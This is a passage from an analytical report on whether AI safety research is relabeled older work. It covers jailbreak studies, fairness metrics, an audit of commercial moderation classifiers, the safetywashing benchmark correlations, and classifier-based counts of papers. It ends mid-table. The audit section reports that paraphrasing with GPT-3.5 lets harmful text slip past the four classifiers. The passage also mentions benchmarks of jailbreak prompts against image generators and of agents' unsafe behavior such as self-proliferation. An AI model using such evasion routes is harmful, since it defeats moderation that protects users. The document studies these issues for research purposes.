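The limit on how much an attacker may change a picture ensures that the correct answer stays the same. Without it, he could replace the cat with a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". The limit disappeared in work on chatbots for a good reason. A chatbot should withhold instructions for a bomb whatever the prompt looks like, so Rando and colleagues see no equally natural place to draw a line. But without a limit, researchers lose their common standard of measurement. Using language models as judges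 adds to the problem, since many setups count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless to a criminal.

Jailbreak research also studies a different kind of failure. Before 2023, most adversarial research on classifiers concerned incorrect outputs, such as labeling a bus an ostrich. A chatbot that gives correct instructions for a bomb has failed only in the sense that its developer did not want it to answer. Jailbreak research therefore concerns which requests a model will carry out, which is much closer to the problem of alignment.

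Rando and colleagues think the change has made it harder for the field to measure its own progress, and warn that another decade of work may achieve little. They also report a rival view, that researchers have finally given up a toy problem for the real one. Both sides agree that the problem changed. The 2021 agenda had asked researchers to move away from small, invisible changes to inputs, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both that agenda and the later complaint.

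Sometimes a research field kept its name while its goal changed. "Machine unlearning" originally meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the resulting model was indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. Exact methods exist for that task. Researchers now also use the term for removing a whole subject from a language model, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while leaving ordinary biology intact. This newer goal has no comparably exact definition. Someone who only counted papers on unlearning would miss this real shift toward catastrophic risk.

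Most research on language models' refusals is therefore redirection. The same community still runs the same cycle, in which one team publishes a defense, another breaks it and a third trains on the attacks that worked. The image experiments from 2023 can fairly be described as a continuation of that cycle, but the later work differs more because both its target and its way of judging success are new. There is stronger reason to doubt what the redirection achieved. A study that gets a chatbot to swear can use the same method and label as one that gets it to help with a weapon, but only the weapon study is catastrophic-risk work.

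### A fairness measure and its travels

Fairness researchers often start with demographic parity, which compares how frequently two groups receive a given decision:

DP = |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1)|

Ŷ = 1 means that the program makes the decision in question, and G is the person's group. If a bank's program approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the gap is |0.45 − 0.60| = 0.15. A gap of zero means that the program approves both groups at the same rate.

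Demographic parity ignores every other difference between the groups. Suppose 80 of the white applicants and 50 of the Black applicants have a steady income, and the program approves 70 percent of people with a steady income and 20 percent of people without one, whatever their race. It approves 56 + 4 = 60 white applicants and 35 + 10 = 45 Black applicants, which gives the same gap of 0.15. A second measure, conditional statistical parity, compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect. If that respect is having a steady income, the gap is zero. The choice between the two measures depends on whether income is an acceptable reason for the difference, which can't be settled mathematically.

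The definition of demographic parity stayed the same while the label on work using it changed from fairness to safety. A common reference for the measure is *Fairness through awareness*, a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Amodei and colleagues cited it in 2016 when they mentioned fairness as a related problem. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) cites it for the definition used to test what the paper calls "AI Safety Moderation" classifiers.

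Chatbot makers began including bias tests in their safety reports largely because of how they train their models. After its first stage of training, a language model tends to reproduce the prejudice and abuse in its source text. As Carlini and colleagues describe, developers then adjust it toward principles such as being "helpful and harmless". This second stage is meant to reduce bias, along with profanity and toxic language, so it was natural to test for them together.

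Alicia Parrish and colleagues released BBQ in 2021 and called it a bias benchmark. It gives a model a short scene that leaves something open, such as which of two people had trouble using a phone, and checks whether the model picks the older person instead of answering that there isn't enough information. In 2024 Stanford researchers included existing BBQ questions in a collection named HELM Safety, and OpenAI reported BBQ scores among the safety evaluations for its model o1.

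Fairness researchers seem to have mostly kept the vocabulary of ethics, since Silva and Oduro found hardly any papers on race that described racial harm in safety terms. Such papers should be common if thousands of fairness researchers had adopted the safety label for money or attention. The relabeling of fairness work has happened mainly in model reports, benchmark collections and databases compiled to count papers.

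Fairness had a weaker claim to being part of AI safety before 2023 than robustness did. Juric and colleagues classed fairness as technical AI safety in 2020, within a category for defining what a system should do, and treated AI ethics as a separate branch of AI safety. Others did not follow this classification consistently. None of the four headings in the 2021 agenda is fairness, and Toner and Acharya left it out of the three areas they searched in 2022, though they said their list was not exhaustive. Relabeling therefore describes what happened to the tests that companies moved, but not to the field that invented them.

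### An audit of moderation classifiers

Achara and Chhabra's audit covers robustness, fairness and content moderation together. They tested four commercial classifiers that sort text into safe and unsafe, one each from OpenAI and Clarifai and two from Google (Perspective and a service in its Cloud Natural Language product). Such classifiers are used to moderate websites, and now also to keep harmful text out of the data on which customers retrain language models. OpenAI, for example, requires a check with its classifier before customers retrain its GPT models.

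Most of Achara and Chhabra's test data consisted of online comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had released in 2019 for research on toxicity. The comments were labeled with any gender, ethnic group, disability or sexual orientation they mentioned. Achara and Chhabra added 1,147 comments from political forums on Reddit, which three graduate students sorted into left-leaning and right-leaning. The main tests used no conversations with chatbots.

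To measure fairness, Achara and Chhabra compared how often each classifier flagged comments about different groups. OpenAI's classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.033 for disability, 0.051 for ethnicity, 0.074 for gender and 0.132 for sexual orientation. The last figure means that the share of comments it flagged differed by 13.2 percentage points between those that mentioned heterosexual people and those that mentioned other orientations. Google's Cloud classifier had the smallest gaps, but it also flagged far more comments than the others, and some of its 16 categories may have little to do with safety. A small gap doesn't make a classifier good, because a baseline that flagged comments at random was also almost perfectly fair by this measure, though it was useless as a moderator.

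For robustness, they altered the comments in two ways that should preserve the meaning. They passed one sentence through machine translation by way of German, or they had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite the comment. They then calculated how much the share of flagged comments changed:

change = |average of C(X) − average of C(X*)|

C outputs 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. X is the original set of comments, and X* is the altered set. The table shows the lowest and highest changes, in percentage points, across the five sets of comments.

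| Classifier | After translation | After rewriting by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.7 to 5.7 | 20.1 to 31.8 |
| Perspective | 1.3 to 2.6 | 7.3 to 14.4 |
| Google Cloud | 2.8 to 6.4 | 8.8 to 17.4 |
| Clarifai | 1.7 to 2.9 | 5.4 to 12.8 |

The formula can understate the effect, because a comment that goes from safe to unsafe cancels one that goes the other way. When the Reddit comments that OpenAI's classifier had flagged were rewritten, it still flagged only 35 percent of them. Achara and Chhabra conclude that people could get harmful text past all four systems by paraphrasing it.

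Their examples weaken this conclusion somewhat. GPT-3.5 changed "ignorant" to "uninformed" in one comment and "looks like a slob" to "looks unkempt" in another. A human moderator might well remove the original and leave the politer version. Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand and judged that 35 had become harmless, but a comment can become much milder without becoming harmless. They also counted a comment as unsafe at a score of 0.5, although the makers of Perspective recommend at least 0.7, and Perspective's fairness improved at the higher setting.

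Very little of the audit's design depends on chatbots. Lucas Dixon and colleagues measured unintended bias in text classifiers in 2018 and presented their results at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The audit contributes a comparison of four commercial products that outsiders can test only by sending them text. By this report's definition, it is relabeled work, because a researcher in 2019 could have studied the same question with much the same data and called it content moderation.

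Online platforms' "trust and safety" departments applied the word "safety" to content moderation long before chatbots, which is the basis for arguing that moderation was not relabeled. But those departments used software to protect users from one another, whereas AI safety treats the software itself as a possible source of harm. A classifier that checks a chatbot's answers belongs to both traditions.

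A classifier for chatbot conversations may also have to detect harmful requests that contain no offensive language. A toxicity classifier would have no reason to flag a polite request for help with growing a dangerous virus, because it contains no slur, threat or obscenity. Stopping that request requires a filter that can identify answers that would help someone do serious damage, and building one takes knowledge of biology as well as of bad language. Running an unchanged hate-speech classifier on chatbot conversations is relabeling, but building this new filter is redirection, even if the company assigns it to its old moderation team and gives it the same place in the software.

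### ActiveFence becomes Alice

A single company can do both kinds of work. ActiveFence, an Israeli firm founded in 2018, sold protection to online platforms that publish users' posts. In *Why We Became Alice*, Bar (2026) recalls how its staff searched the worst parts of the internet for extremist propaganda, manipulation campaigns, fraud and other abuse, and helped platforms keep up as abusers changed tactics. The company renamed itself Alice in January 2026. According to Calcalist's *ActiveFence rebrands as Alice, shifting focus to AI model security*, it has raised $140 million and has about 350 employees. Its clients and partners include Amazon, TikTok and the AI companies Cohere and Black Forest Labs.

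Alice now sells three products for companies that build or use AI: WonderBuild, WonderFence and WonderCheck. Together they stress-test models and agents before launch, guard live conversations and watch for changes afterward. All three draw on the Rabbit Hole, a collection of real online threats that grew out of the company's years of work for platforms. In November 2026 Alice published a benchmark of 14 image generators. The company sent them 1,510 prompts designed to get past their safeguards, and half of the resulting images were unsafe.

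Many of the harms are old, and so is the knowledge of how people abuse online services. Guarding live conversations resembles the company's earlier work, except that a chatbot replaces one of the users. Testing before launch differs more from that work, because a developer can question a model thousands of times before the public sees it, while a platform cannot examine its users before they post. Attacks on AI agents through hidden instructions also had no close equivalent on a message board.

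Bar attributes the change to the technology, because models learned from the malicious material the company had spent years tracking and can now produce more of it in seconds. The chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Calcalist that growing revenue was a reason for the new name. Both explanations are compatible with a real change in the work. The product descriptions suggest that the company has redirected some of its work to testing models and agents, building on a moderation business that continues under another name.

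Alice doesn't call itself an AI safety company, which gives it a simple defense against a charge of relabeling. Bar describes it as a "Trust, Safety, and Security company", which adds "Security" to the old name of the platforms' moderation departments. An analyst who put Alice on a list of AI safety organizations would be the one relabeling it. Adding all 350 of its employees to the 2025 headcount of about 1,100 would raise it by nearly a third. Neither Bar nor Calcalist says how many of them work on AI models rather than social platforms, or what share of their tests deals with catastrophic harm.

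## Benchmark experiments: do safety tests measure more than capability?

Research histories can show whether the questions behind a line of work changed, but not whether a higher score on a safety test reflects more than a more capable model. If models score higher simply because they know more and reason better, a company can advertise an ordinary upgrade as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far existing safety tests allow this. The title refers to presenting capability gains, or work that does little for safety, as progress in safety. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a year earlier.

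Safetywashing and relabeling can occur separately. Relabeling gives an existing research question a new name, while safetywashing concerns what people claim a result achieves. Safety researchers can build a new test that is easy to use for safetywashing, and a fairness test from before 2023 may be hard to use that way.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, covers 22 chat models and 24 base models (models trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as assistants). All were open models, such as Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and were far weaker than the models of 2026.

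Ren and colleagues ran every model on 14 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that scores on hard and easy tests were comparable.

They then looked for the set of weights that best summarizes the table in a single number per model. If C is the matrix of correlations between the benchmarks, these weights are the list v that satisfies

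C v = λ v

for the largest possible λ. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Benchmarks that agree with most of the others get more weight. With m benchmarks, λ/m is the share of the variation between models that the component explains, which was 71 percent for chat models and 72 percent for base models. The capability score of model i is its weighted total:

capability scoreᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ Aᵢⱼ

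Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This measure uses only the order of the models. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

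The table applies the method to five invented models.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.35 | 50 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 0.35 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 0.00 | 45 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 80 | 75 |

When there are only two capability benchmarks and they correlate positively, each gets a weight of 1/√2. Model B is half a standard deviation below average in mathematics and exactly average in knowledge, so its capability score is (−0.5 + 0)/√2 = −0.35. The models' ranking on truthfulness is the same as their ranking on capability, except that B and D are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance they add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. A developer who replaced model B with model E could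 report a rise in truthfulness from 50 to 80 without having worked on it, while jailbreak resistance would fall from 85 to 75.

### Which tests tracked capability

Ren and colleagues also released a longer preprint, which covers 26 chat models and more areas of safety but uses 12 capability benchmarks. The table gives the correlations for chat models in both versions.

| What the test covers | Test | Conference paper | Preprint |
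|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench | Not reported | 0.79 |
| Alignment with users' preferences | Chatbot Arena | Not reported | 0.62 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Not seeking power in text games | MACHIAVELLI | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.73 | −0.67 |
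| Bias when the answer is unknown | BBQ Ambiguous | 0.29 | −0.37 |
| Bias in stereotyped sentences | CrowS-Pairs | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Robustness to altered text | AdvGLUE | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robustness to automated jailbreaks | HarmBench (GCG attack) | Negative | −0.28 |
| Calibration | Calibration error | None found | 0.20 |
| Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | WMDP | −0.87 | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks in the preprint correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions test whether a model repeats popular errors, worked much like another test of knowledge. So did ETHICS, though a model that can recognize a wrong act may still commit one. Bias, calibration error and resistance to jailbreaks were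 mostly separate from capability. More capable models flattered users more and scored higher on tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

The preprint's results differed for two kinds of robustness. Classifiers that did well on ordinary photographs also did well on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs (correlation 0.98), but they did not do better against small pixel changes chosen by an attacker (−0.42). For the invented road-sign group, this suggests that better general vision might solve much of the problem with fog but not the problem with stickers meant to fool the classifier.

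The result for calibration depends on the formula. Researchers often use the Brier score, for which lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

In this formula, c is the confidence a model reports, and a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model always reports 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time, and another always reports 95 percent and is right 95 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score. In the preprint, chat models' Brier scores on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy, while their calibration error had a correlation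 of only 0.20.

The two versions of the paper differ in places. For MACHIAVELLI, their correlations with capability are almost equal in size but opposite in sign, which suggests that one version scored the test in the wrong direction. The conference paper concludes that more capable models seek power less, while the preprint's figure implies that they seek it more. The correlation for BBQ Ambiguous also changes sign for chat models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is one of the 14 capability benchmarks in the conference paper but a safety test in the preprint, where its correlation with capability is 0.78.

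Tests of bias and of resistance to attacks on image classifiers, which came from older fields, were mostly distinct from capability, while tests of alignment with users' preferences and of scalable oversight, which safety researchers had promoted as their own subjects, were among the least distinct. A funder who excluded older fields to avoid safetywashing would therefore have dropped some of the tests least prone to it.

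### What a correlation across models leaves open

Work on a safety test can be useful even when its scores correlate highly with capability. Suppose a team develops a training method that raises the truthfulness score of the invented model C from 60 to 75 without changing its mathematics or knowledge scores. Model C is now more truthful than its capability would predict, even though truthfulness and capability still rise together across the other models. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be a fair measure when researchers compare calibration methods on a single model, but they argue that such rules of use are weak. Early research on corrupted images, for example, used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them.

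Their two recommendations are also in tension. They want new safety tests to have a low correlation with capability, but they want new training methods to raise that correlation, so that models become safer as they become more capable. Chat training may already have done this for one test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, where the correlation was −0.25 for base models and 0.55 for chat models. If safety researchers fully succeeded in making safety rise with capability, their test would look like a capability test by this method.

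A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the paper's companion post, argued that more capable models tend to be newer and that developers may have applied more safety research to them. Capability and safety would then rise together even if neither caused the other. The reader added that including more models with strong safety training could lower a correlation. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations do not establish cause and may not persist in later models, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models grow.

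Capability gains can also make a system safer. A model that understands its instructions better may cause fewer accidents, and that benefit counts whether or not a safety team produced it. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that models better at following instructions generally acted more safely. The benefit was partial, and the measure excluded tasks that the agent failed to execute. Ren and colleagues do not deny such benefits, but argue that if ordinary progress will fix a problem anyway, an additional researcher can do more good elsewhere. They also note that the same progress increases what a malicious user can do, so a rise in truthfulness does not show that total risk has fallen.

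With only 22 models, a correlation can also depend heavily on which models are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared R-Judge, which asks a model to pick out unsafe behavior in records of what agents did, with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Among seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random samples of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

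A correlation with capability was just as unstable. Among the first nine models, R-Judge scores for recognizing harmless records correlated with MMLU at 0.85, which would have made R-Judge look like a capability test. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. But when R-Judge scores for the same 20 models gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71. Whether a benchmark seems to measure capability can therefore depend on how it is scored.

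### Experiments on newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They removed eight benchmarks whose scores barely separated the models or depended too much on the format of the answers. They then checked whether benchmarks with the same stated subject rank models in the same order, and whether those with different subjects rank them differently.

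Tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content frequently disagreed with other safety tests of the same subject. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another, which partly supports the earlier finding. Some of these relations were negative. More capable models did worse on privacy, for example. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and explaining the models' answers required separate scores for the two kinds of test. These patterns held for models from before and after October 2024.

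Desai and colleagues also found that tests in which a language model grades free-form answers resembled one another more than tests about the same topic did. Two safety tests may therefore agree because they use the same kind of judge. Tests of bias may also disagree and still be valid, since "bias" can mean several things.

Developers adopted the bias benchmark BBQ for their safety reports. Some of its scenes leave the answer open, but others supply the missing information, so a model can answer those correctly through careful reading. In the preprint, scores on these fuller scenes correlated with capability at 0.77, and Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for presenting BBQ scores as a safety result. Desai and colleagues found that overall accuracy on BBQ was closer to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. Yet this accuracy is often the only bias result that companies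 publish with a new commercial model. A higher score in a company's report may therefore mostly reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

A fairness formula can have a similar problem. One part of a benchmark called DecodingTrust has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, sex and education, then measures the demographic parity gap in its predictions. More capable models tended to have larger gaps. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models may reflect real income inequalities more accurately. The test would then penalize a model for describing an unfair society accurately, which is different from making unfair decisions about people.

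Tests of behavior have separated safety from capability more clearly. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents behave unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the least safe. Ren and colleagues had analyzed the same kind of vote, from what was then called Chatbot Arena, as a safety test measuring alignment. Within about a year, *PropensityBench* used it to measure capability.

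*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, scored 15 recent models separately on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol scored more than a point higher than Kimi K2.6 on capability but barely higher on avoiding harm. These comparisons cover a few models and one subject, but they suggest that the newest models can still improve in capability without becoming safer.

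Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that some safety tests share something beyond knowledge. They adjusted AgentHarm scores for each model's results on MMLU and GPQA, then compared them with a separate jailbreak test. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72, with a wide 95 percent interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, so their agreement supports them as measures of that trait, not of safety in general. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models in the main comparison, but the score alone does not show how often it refused and how often it tried and failed.

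A safety score may measure neither trait. R-Judge labels 52.7 percent of its records unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them, so its recall would be 1, and its precision would be 0.527. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable answers, though the program has not examined a single record.

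### When a capability test is safety work

The 2024 experiment is misleading if applied mechanically to dangerous-capability evaluations. On WMDP, whose questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security, Ren and colleagues count a high score as unsafe, so the correlation with capability is negative. Without that reversal, it would be strongly positive, as it should be for a good test, because a more knowledgeable model usually knows more about viruses. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* deals with the problem by separating diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of ability, from benchmarks on which researchers try to raise the score. The paper's method is for the second kind.

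A correlation also doesn't show what level of capability is dangerous. If a virology test ranked every model exactly as MMLU does, a developer could predict from MMLU which of its models knew the most virology. It would still need the virology test to find out whether that model could get a novice through the hardest step in growing a virus.

The four biologists whom the road-sign group hired could run such a test. Suppose they give 100 novices a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as growing a dangerous virus. Five of the 50 with only ordinary internet access succeed, compared with 20 of the 50 who also use the chatbot. The developer has already promised not to release any model that more than doubles the success rate until a filter reliably blocks this kind of help. The chatbot quadruples the rate, so the developer must have a working filter before releasing it. The evaluation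 therefore changes what the public can get from the model, even though the model's knowledge stays the same.

Companies could use such results under their existing rules, since most of the safety frameworks that Silva and Oduro surveyed require action when a model gains abilities of this kind. A company may still ignore its own rule or use a vague threshold to explain away an awkward result, but the rule gives the evaluation a purpose that a general ability score lacks.

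A rise in a model's GPQA score from 60 to 80 percent shows that the model is better at science. If no safeguard, release date or research plan depends on the score, reporting it under the heading "safety" only relabels a capability result. The same is true of SWE-bench and FrontierMath, which the 2024 survey of technical safety research listed among the field's outputs.

The GPQA paper proposes using the benchmark for safety research, in the hope that its difficulty will allow experiments in which human experts try to get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. Researchers could keep the model fixed and compare two ways of supervising it. If supervisors using one method accept far fewer wrong answers, the experiment has measured a difference in oversight that the model's own GPQA score cannot show. Ren and colleagues object that much work on scalable oversight has instead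 pursued higher scores on questions of this kind.

Whether a capability evaluation informs a safety decision depends on how people use it. One can ask the developer what it would do after a high score that it would not do after a low one. Adding a filter, restricting access or running a more realistic trial would connect the test to safety, but announcing the score would not. Wang and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to state the intended decision along with the result. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends that their designers follow established principles of risk management. This recommendation fits the safety engineers' complaint that AI developers borrow the vocabulary of safety without setting a level of acceptable risk.

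A benchmark's relevance to safety can change with how it is used, even if the test stays the same. SWE-bench would become relevant to safety if a company resolved to tighten its security once a model could do most of its engineers' work, and used the benchmark to decide when to begin a fuller assessment. WMDP can serve both as a quick first check for dangerous knowledge and as a measure of whether unlearning has removed it. If developers began to apply unlearning to their most capable models, WMDP's correlation with capability could even reverse, as the post's reader pointed out. Classifying evaluation papers by the names of their benchmarks would miss these differences.

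## Paper counts under broad and narrow definitions

Researchers who measure the whole field cannot ask about each of tens of thousands of papers individually, so they write a definition of AI safety and use software to apply it to titles and abstracts. Four such studies cover the years around 2023, and the highest count of safety papers is about twenty times the lowest.

ETO searched AI research worldwide. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 12 conferences to measure how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Silva and Oduro searched 10 conferences, most of which Roytburg and Miller also searched, to study how the field treats racial harm. A tracker released in 2026 covers three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

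| Study | What it searched | Years | Definition | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with an English title or abstract | 2018–2023 | Broad | About 45,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | Broad | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics terms |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 2,182 |
| Conference tracker | 55,794 papers from three conferences | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 2,328 |

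### What each definition lets in

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with few harmful side effects. It wanted to capture most of what anyone might plausibly mean by the term, so the definition includes explainability, user training, systems that coordinate with people, robustness and bias. But the side effects must follow directly from what a deployed system does, so a paper on how widespread AI might destabilize governments does not qualify. Policy papers often don't qualify either, and research agendas usually don't, which would rule out "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". ETO's count therefore includes a lot of work on older machine learning topics but little of the strategic writing about catastrophic risk.

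Roytburg and Miller's definition is also broad. They told a language model that AI safety is about the technical challenge of making advanced systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and they listed robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) alongside value alignment and catastrophic risk. As examples, they told it to accept a paper on a method that makes a language model less likely to generate harmful content and to reject one on a defense against ordinary cyberattacks.

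Silva and Oduro chose a narrower definition, which underlies the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies. They count a paper as AI safety if it deals with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophic risk. They class work on the robustness and explanation of narrower models as "reliability", most work on social bias as "ethics", and everything else as "general machine learning".

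The rule for adversarial attacks follows the distinction between relabeling and redirection quite closely. It classifies attacks on vision models as reliability work and attacks on language models or agents as safety work. If the classifier applied the rule correctly, the hypothetical road-sign group could not get a paper on stickers counted as safety by adding a sentence about AI safety. Its work would count once it started attacking agents that read web pages.

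The rule for interpretability is much looser. Any paper that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety, even if it examines a tiny experimental model. The study's "narrow" definition therefore covers more than work on catastrophic risk.

The tracker sorts papers into almost the same four classes as Silva and Oduro, and both studies used DeepSeek models to do the sorting. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, they also start from the same number of accepted papers at the three conferences both cover. Agreement between their results therefore shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is only weak evidence that another definition or another kind of model would give the same answer.

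Shares from different studies are not comparable. ETO's 45,000 articles made up about 2 percent of AI research, while Silva and Oduro's much narrower definition covers 6.4 percent of conference papers in 2025. ETO's share is lower because its denominator is so large, which works out to more than two million articles from every discipline that uses AI. Research on the newest models is a far smaller part of that total than of the NeurIPS program.

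### How often the software is wrong

According to ETO's *Documentation* for its article database, staff began building the classifier by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that seemed likely to concern safety and marking each one as relevant or not. To see how stable the written definition was, other researchers applied it again to 256 of the articles, and their judgments matched the first set 75 percent of the time.

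ETO then wrote 83 separate rules for guessing whether an article was about safety. Of these, 69 used words, text patterns or dates, and 14 used groups of similar articles. ETO applied the rules to the articles that staff had read and to 15,000 more that nobody had, and combined the results into a rough label for each article. Finally, it trained a simple statistical model to reproduce the rough labels and ran the model on its whole collection.

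ETO gives publication year as an example of the information such rules could use. A rule might, for instance, accept an article that mentions "alignment" only if it appeared after 2015. That would exclude many papers on aligning images or gene sequences, but it would also build a rise over time into the labels used to train the model. ETO does not say how many rules used dates or how they used them, so the size of the effect on the growth figure is unclear.

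ETO tested the model on articles it had set aside. Precision, the share of articles labeled safety that staff also considered safety, was 73.1 percent. Recall, the share of staff's safety articles that the model found, was 79.8 percent. If both rates held for the full collection, about 12,000 of the 45,000 articles would be false positives, and the model would have missed about 8,000 others. The total would then be roughly right, even though many articles would be mislabeled.

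The rates may not hold for the full collection. ETO's published scores imply that about three in ten test articles were about safety, compared with about one in fifty across AI research. A larger share of unrelated articles gives the classifier many more chances to label one as safety by mistake, so precision could be well below 73 percent.

Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers in two steps. They first kept any paper that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, drawn from surveys of each field. The safety terms included "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem" but also "testing" and "validation", which are common throughout machine learning. This step left 11,831 papers. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to judge whether each paper's main contribution was in safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

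The keyword filter found 91 percent of a sample of 75 known safety papers. But Roytburg and Miller took the sample from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so it was unlikely to include papers that the filter would miss because they used different vocabulary. The filter was also uneven across similar conferences, passing 13 percent of papers from NeurIPS but only 6 percent from ICLR. The language model then rejected nearly half of the NeurIPS papers that had passed, but only 11 of the 613 from ICLR.

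Roytburg and Miller's check of the language model looks better. Two people judged 120 of its decisions, and each agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. However, the two agreed on 111 of 120 papers, which is 92.5 percent, so the figure seems to be the uncorrected rate of agreement.

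The difference matters in Silva and Oduro's study. Their first step sorted all 69,290 papers into the four classes and kept 3,172 as possible safety papers. The second step scored how central the safety concern was to each paper and dropped those in which it was only a side note, which left 2,182. To check this "motivation" label, they had a second model, Gemma 4, score a sample of the safety and ethics papers. The two models agreed on 85 percent of papers, but kappa was only 0.46:

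κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) ≈ (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

Chance agreement is high because both models passed most papers. The first passed 77 percent, and a chance figure of 72 percent implies that the second passed about 91 percent. If both had labeled papers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.72 of them. Silva and Oduro also report a value of 0.79 for a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided labels. They still call motivation their weakest label, although when one of them reviewed 34 papers on which the models had disagreed about it, her judgment matched the study's model on 29.

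In the first step, the two models made the same decision to keep or drop a paper 98 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. The human reviewer examined 30 disagreements and found that the study's model had kept 18 papers she would have dropped and dropped none she would have kept. Silva and Oduro had designed the first step to err toward keeping papers. The tracker's makers instead published the classifier's reasoning for every paper so that others can dispute individual decisions.

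### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro matched titles within each conference and year and found 4,317 papers that both their study and Roytburg and Miller's had covered. Roytburg and Miller had classified 1,882 of these as safety papers. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's narrow study had classified those 1,882.

| Class in the narrow study | Share of the 1,882 | Papers |
|---|---|---|
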